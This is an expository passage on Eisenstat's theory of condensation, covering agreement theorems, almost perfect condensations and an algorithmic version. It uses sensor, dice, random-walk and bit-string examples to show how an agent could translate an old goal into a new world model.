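The two sensors in the corridor show how this differs from ordinary compression. Each report contains 7 bits, and the two together contain 12, because both include the square. There are several ways to organise the description:

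| Pieces of the description | Bits read for sensor 1 | Bits read for sensor 2 | Bits read for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square, and five separate bits for each sensor | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| One undivided block | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Each report stored in full | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Compression alone can't distinguish the top two rows, since both take 12 bits in total. Condensation favours the top row, which stores the old concept of a square as a separate piece.

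Eisenstat proves an agreement theorem for condensations. For any set of observables, the pieces of one perfect condensation whose labels include the whole set are together a function of the corresponding pieces of any other, and vice versa. With two observables, only one piece can have both on its label, and the theorem reduces to the result that two natural latents determine each other.

The theorem limits which parts of its new model an agent has to search to translate an old goal. If both of its models are perfect condensations of the same observations, an old concept must be a function of the new pieces whose labels cover the same observations or more. For example, a goal about the temperature of one container depends only on new pieces that affect both of that container's chunks, so the agent can ignore the rest of the new model.

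However, this requires more of the new model than Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does. Their theorem applies even if Bob stores everything in one undivided block, because the block is a mediator. Condensation excludes such a block because it scores badly on questions about a single sensor. But the agreement then holds in both directions and covers many concepts at once.

### Matching one concept with one or with several

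Perfect condensations are rare, since a single observation seldom determines a concept exactly. In a research programme from July 2026, Eisenstat works with a weaker condition called almost perfect condensation, which has three requirements. The description must not have too many pieces. Each piece must be recoverable, to a good approximation, from any large enough selection of the observations on its label. Groups of pieces must be nearly independent, apart from what they share through broader pieces.

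For example, suppose there are many dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. Each die is used in many observations, paired with various other dice. A single sum is very weak evidence about either die's bias, but a die's bias can be estimated quite precisely from many sums that include it. The biases can therefore serve as the pieces of an almost perfect condensation.

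How closely two such condensations match depends on how much the labels within each one differ. Eisenstat calls a condensation well separated if any two of its labels differ by more than a set number of observations, with an exception for pieces that affect only one observation. If both condensations are well separated, there is a bijection between their pieces, and each piece nearly determines its partner. If only one is well separated, each of its pieces corresponds to a group of pieces in the other. If neither is, a small set of pieces in one condensation nearly determines each piece of the other, but there may be no way to pair the pieces up.

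A random walk shows how the pairing can fail. Suppose a walker moves one step left or right at a time. Alice's model keeps the walker's position after 10,000 steps, which is typically about 100 steps from the start. Bob's model keeps the positions after 9,900 and 10,100 steps. Neither of Bob's positions is the natural one to pair with Alice's. Together they give hers to within about 7 steps, while either one alone gives it only to within about 10.

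The lack of a bijection matters little when translating a utility function. A bridge φ can take several new variables as inputs, so U∘φ is well defined as long as those variables together determine the old one. If Alice wants the walker to be to the right of its starting point, Bob's two positions will usually determine whether it is.

The conditions for agreement are difficult to meet when concepts are similar in scale. Eisenstat gives the example of a picture of a tree, with one piece for the tree's approximate position and shape and others for its branches. If the branches are tiny compared with the tree, we can leave out any one of them and still recover the overall shape, but we can't if a branch makes up much of the tree. The theory would then offer little help to an agent whose goal depended on whether a large branch counted as part of the tree's shape.

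Condensation also has a version for individual strings, which is closer to K(old|new), the complexity of recovering the old model from the new one. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a simple form of it. A top program prints all the observations using a list of shorter strings. To score a question, we delete as many strings as we can while the program still gets the relevant observations right, then add up the lengths of what remains. For a picture of two red squares on a black background, the list would ideally contain one string for red squares in general and one for each particular square. Printing a single pixel of a square takes the top program and two of these strings, which is inefficient, but the same strings are enough to print every pixel in that square.

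This version fails when the pieces are smaller than a bit. Consider 1,000 random bits, of which 70% are ones. A good code uses the 70% figure to store them in about 881 bits. But if each bit has its own string, every string takes at least one bit, so the total is at least 1,000 bits even with the figure. A new model could then drop the figure without worsening its score, even if the old goal was about the proportion of ones. The post credits Eisenstat with an approach that avoids this, in which the top program supplies a probability distribution over the other strings and each string's length is counted as the negative logarithm of its probability. A one then counts as about 0.51 bits and a zero as about 1.74, and a model that dropped the figure would need more than 100 extra bits.
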